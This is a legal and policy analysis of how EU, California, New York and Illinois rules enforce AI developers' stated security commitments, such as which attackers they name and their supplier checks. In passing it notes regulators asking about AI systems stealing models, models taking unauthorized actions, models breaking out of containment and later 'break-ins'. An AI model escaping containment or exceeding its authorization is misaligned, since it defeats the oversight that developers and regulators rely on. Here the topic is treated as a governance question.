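A signatory that met its Security Goal could still be in breach of the Act, because adherence to the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET overstates the Code's effect when it writes that signatories enjoy a "presumption of conformity", though it is probably right that they will have less paperwork than other providers. The risk is greatest for a company that names only gangs and insiders as attackers. If the Commission thinks the company's model plainly needed protection from states, the company can't prove that it complied with the Act just by showing that it did everything the Code requires.

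A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, isn't bound by a Security Goal. The Commission can still ask the company which attackers its security is meant to stop, and the same fines apply if the company refuses to answer or gives a misleading answer. The Commission can also fine a non-signatory for inadequate security, but it would first have to establish which attackers the company should have planned for.

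Signing the Code can also affect the size of a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments made in codes of practice, but doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. A company that had kept nearly all its commitments could reasonably ask for a lower fine, while one that promised to stop state hackers and then cut the budget for doing so might face a higher one.

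### The first formal requests

The Commission first used these powers in August 2026, the month it acquired them, to request information from AI companies. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August, so at least some must have gone out by then.

The Commission sent two sets of requests. One set covered copyright and summaries of training data, which have no bearing on attackers. The other covered safety and security and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission didn't name these developers at first, but Mondaq's *AI round up August 2026* (2026) reports that they were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The figure of "more than 30" companies often appears beside both sets, but Mondaq attaches it to the requests about copyright and training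 data.

According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the safety questions covered how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models. They also covered what access companies give outside evaluators, how they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Mondaq's round-up also lists questions about tests for cyber risks, safeguards against unauthorized actions by models, and plans for when a model breaks out of containment.

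The AI Office has asked about theft by AI systems, which fits the Code's definition of insider threats. "People" is a much broader category, and a company could answer by listing its defences without saying whom they would stop. The accounts don't show whether the AI Office asked companies to distinguish between criminals and states. If it didn't, that would be an obvious follow-up question.

The only known later step is that the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' break-ins, as ECO reported in November. An information request is a preliminary tool and doesn't imply that a company has broken the Act. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the AI Office's choices in its first months of enforcement will shape whether companies take the Code seriously or treat it as a "voluntary gesture". How seriously they take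 the Security Goal depends largely on whether the AI Office asks them why they left an attacker out.

### California: the company's own words

The case against the company is much simpler in California, where a large developer must "comply with" its framework, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Because the company promised to check every supplier and then stopped, the Attorney General doesn't have to show that its security was inadequate or that a nation-state was likely to attack.

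The promise about suppliers is easier to enforce than the mention of state hackers. How far the named attacker binds the company depends on the rest of the sentence. Here are three invented versions:

- *"We consider state hackers when we design our security."* The company breaks this only if it never considered them.
- *"We design our security to stop state hackers."* The Attorney General would have to show that the design wasn't a serious attempt.
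- *"Our security is sufficient to stop state hackers."* A successful test attack of the same strength could prove this false.

xAI's change of wording between December 2025 and June 2026 took it from something like the third version to something like the second, so it took on less legal risk for each attacker it named.

The company may also have broken the ban on materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, since its website still advertises the supplier checks. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. That exemption would protect a company whose staff misunderstood how a supplier's software worked, but it would be little help to managers who cancelled the checks and kept telling customers that they took place.

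According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the civil penalty for either violation depends on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, and a California State Assembly analysis lists that cut alongside the new exception for good faith.

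The limit applies "per violation", and the section doesn't explain how to count violations. If the company stopped checking 40 suppliers, the Attorney General could argue that it committed 40 violations and owes up to $40 million, which is still only 0.2 per cent of its revenue. The company would answer that it made one decision and broke one promise. The section also penalises only large developers, although smaller frontier developers are also forbidden to mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

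Someone has to notice a failure first, though, and redactions can make that harder. A company may redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the full text for five years. It could properly remove a list of unchecked suppliers, because the list would help a thief. Removing the words "state hackers" would be harder to justify, because a foreign intelligence service would learn little from knowing that the company had considered it.

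The duty to comply with a framework probably covers its redacted parts, since otherwise a company could escape a commitment by redacting it. But customers and journalists can't check whether a company follows text they can't read, so enforcement would depend on insiders.

SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers may not stop a covered employee from disclosing information if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act. But legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections before the bill passed. If the company had hired an outside specialist to run its supplier checks, that specialist would know the most about their cancellation but would not be protected.

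### New York: a regulator with power to make rules

The same broken promise could bring a larger penalty in New York once the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's text sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If each of the 40 unchecked suppliers counted as a separate violation, and all but the first counted as later ones, the maximum would be $118 million. The state's Attorney General brings these cases and announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review. Private citizens can't sue under the act, but it doesn't affect their rights under other laws.

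New York can also penalise a large developer for failing to publish a "compliant" document. California can too, but New York's requirement to describe security "in detail" gives its Attorney General a stronger case against a framework that is merely vague. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that a framework lacks detail because it names no attackers.

The act also creates a regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the state's Department of Financial Services. In September 2026, Governor Hochul announced Marc Gilman's appointment as deputy director for the RAISE Act. The local radio station WRFA described him as DIGIT's first full-time hire.

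Large developers must register through an online portal by 1 January, according to The Paypers. DIGIT won't learn much about attackers from the registration, because the required statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. A company that fails to file the statement faces a penalty of up to $1,000 a day.

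The state has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently. The Paypers reports that the centre will help DIGIT review the frameworks companies submit. A reviewer who read that a company has "robust protections" could ask which attackers they protect against. The act doesn't give the centre the power to require an answer, but DIGIT may be able to gain that power by making a rule.

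Section 1429 authorises DIGIT to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It also allows DIGIT to consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency, and gives the sending of frameworks to DIGIT as an example. Consider two rules DIGIT might write:

- *"A framework shall state which classes of attacker the developer's security is meant to stop."* This is probably within DIGIT's power, because it requires only more information. DIGIT could also defend it as an explanation of what "in detail" means.
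- *"A developer's security shall withstand ten professionals with $1 million."* This is probably outside DIGIT's power. The act requires developers to describe their security and follow the description, so there is no minimum standard for the rule to implement.

DIGIT could try to defend the second rule by arguing that the act's definition of a framework requires protocols to "mitigate" catastrophic risks, and that protocols too weak to stop a gang don't do that. But the legislature had just repealed a version of the act that required appropriate protection from "sophisticated actors", so a court would probably hesitate to let DIGIT restore that duty by rule.

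The first rule would still change New York's position considerably, because the state now names no class of attacker and would start requiring every large developer to name its own. If DIGIT also wanted a minimum, it could recommend one to the legislature in the annual reports it must produce from January 2028.

### Illinois: what an auditor can check

Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits from January 2028. The Paypers calls them "safety compliance audits", which suggests that auditors will mainly check whether companies follow their own frameworks. An early draft of California's SB 53 would have required such audits of companies' own protocols from 2030, and the California State Assembly said the delay would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

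An auditor could easily find the cancelled supplier checks by asking for the last eight months of records. If the company had instead promised only to encrypt weights and restrict access to staff who need it, without naming any attacker, the auditor could confirm that the encryption was switched on, count the people with access and read a sample of access requests. But the auditor couldn't conclude that these measures were enough, because the company hadn't specified which attackers they had to stop.

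If the framework says that the security is designed to stop state hackers, the auditor can check more. He can ask for the analysis behind the design, compare the measures with RAND's benchmark for state-scale attacks, and ask whether anyone has tested them against a team of comparable skill. An audit is therefore most useful, and riskiest for the company, when the company has named its attackers.

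### Federal pre-emption

Federal law could override all three state laws. President Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). The order can't repeal those laws, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. As of April 2026, the administration was still promoting comprehensive federal legislation to replace the differing state laws, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

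New York has continued to act as if its law will survive. In September, Hochul was still calling on federal leaders to act on AI safety and complained that the Republican leaders of Congress had "left town early". By November, the state had opened its portal and its Attorney General had announced the enforcement unit.

If Congress overrode the state laws, the company in the example could drop its supplier checks without breaking any state duty to follow its framework. The override would not affect the Security Goal the company gave the AI Office.

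### Whether the rules reward vague promises

It would have been safer for the company not to mention suppliers or state hackers in its American framework at all. This suggests a general objection to laws that hold companies to their own descriptions:

1. The law penalises a company for breaking its framework, but not for promising little.
2. A company that names a strong attacker is more likely to break its framework than one that names a weak attacker or none.
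3. The law gives no reward for naming a strong attacker.
4. Companies choose their words partly to limit their legal risk.
5. So the law gives companies a reason to name weak attackers, or to name none.

California's law fits this description well. New York's fits it less well, because a framework that lacks detail may itself be a violation.

Naming a strong attacker is legally risky only if the company promises something about that attacker. A framework can mention state hackers and commit the company only to considering them. So companies may respond to the law as xAI did, by promising less about the attackers they name instead of naming fewer. This is better than not mentioning states, because readers learn that the company regards them as a threat, though they can't conclude that the company would stop a state attack.

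California's penalties are also too small to frighten a large company. If naming state hackers created a 10 per cent chance of a $1 million penalty, the expected cost would be $100,000, less than many companies pay one security engineer. Companies still have an incentive to be vague, but their lawyers are more likely to worry about the publicity from a state lawsuit, or about victims of a theft using the framework as evidence in a claim under another law, than about the fine.

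Concern for its reputation can also lead a company to name more attackers. A company that sells to governments or banks may gain far more from showing that it takes the threat from foreign states seriously than it risks in penalties. But a company's reputation also benefits when it sounds secure, whether or not it is. xAI added states to its list while SB 53 was in force, so the law doesn't deter every company from naming them. OpenAI's framework names no class of outside thief.

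Candour can even attract criticism. The Swiss news site cash.ch reports that Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for digital policy, was asked about warnings from within the industry that AI could wipe out humanity. She replied that they might be marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. Her reply is sensible, but a company's lawyers might take it as a reason to write less about who could misuse its model.

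The best reply to the objection is that, under the EU's rules on theft, a company can break the Code by naming too few attackers. Whether this leads companies to name states depends on how often the AI Office challenges omissions. Suppose a company thinks that naming states would create a 3 per cent chance of a EUR 200 million fine for failing to defend against them, while leaving them out would create a 1 per cent chance of the same fine. The expected fines are EUR 6 million and EUR 2 million, so it leaves them out. If the AI Office began asking every leading developer why it had left states out of its Security Goal, the risk of leaving them out might rise to 5 per cent. The expected fine would then be EUR 10 million, and naming states would be cheaper, before counting the cost of the defences.

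This reply is much weaker for misuse, because the Code sets no minimum for how capable a misuser the safeguards must withstand. A signatory that writes scenarios with skilled, well-funded attackers gives the AI Office a demanding standard to apply to its safeguards, while one that writes easier scenarios is challenged only if an official notices which attackers are missing. The AI Office can, however, evaluate the model itself, an advantage it lacks for theft, and its testers can be more skilled than any attacker in the company's scenarios.
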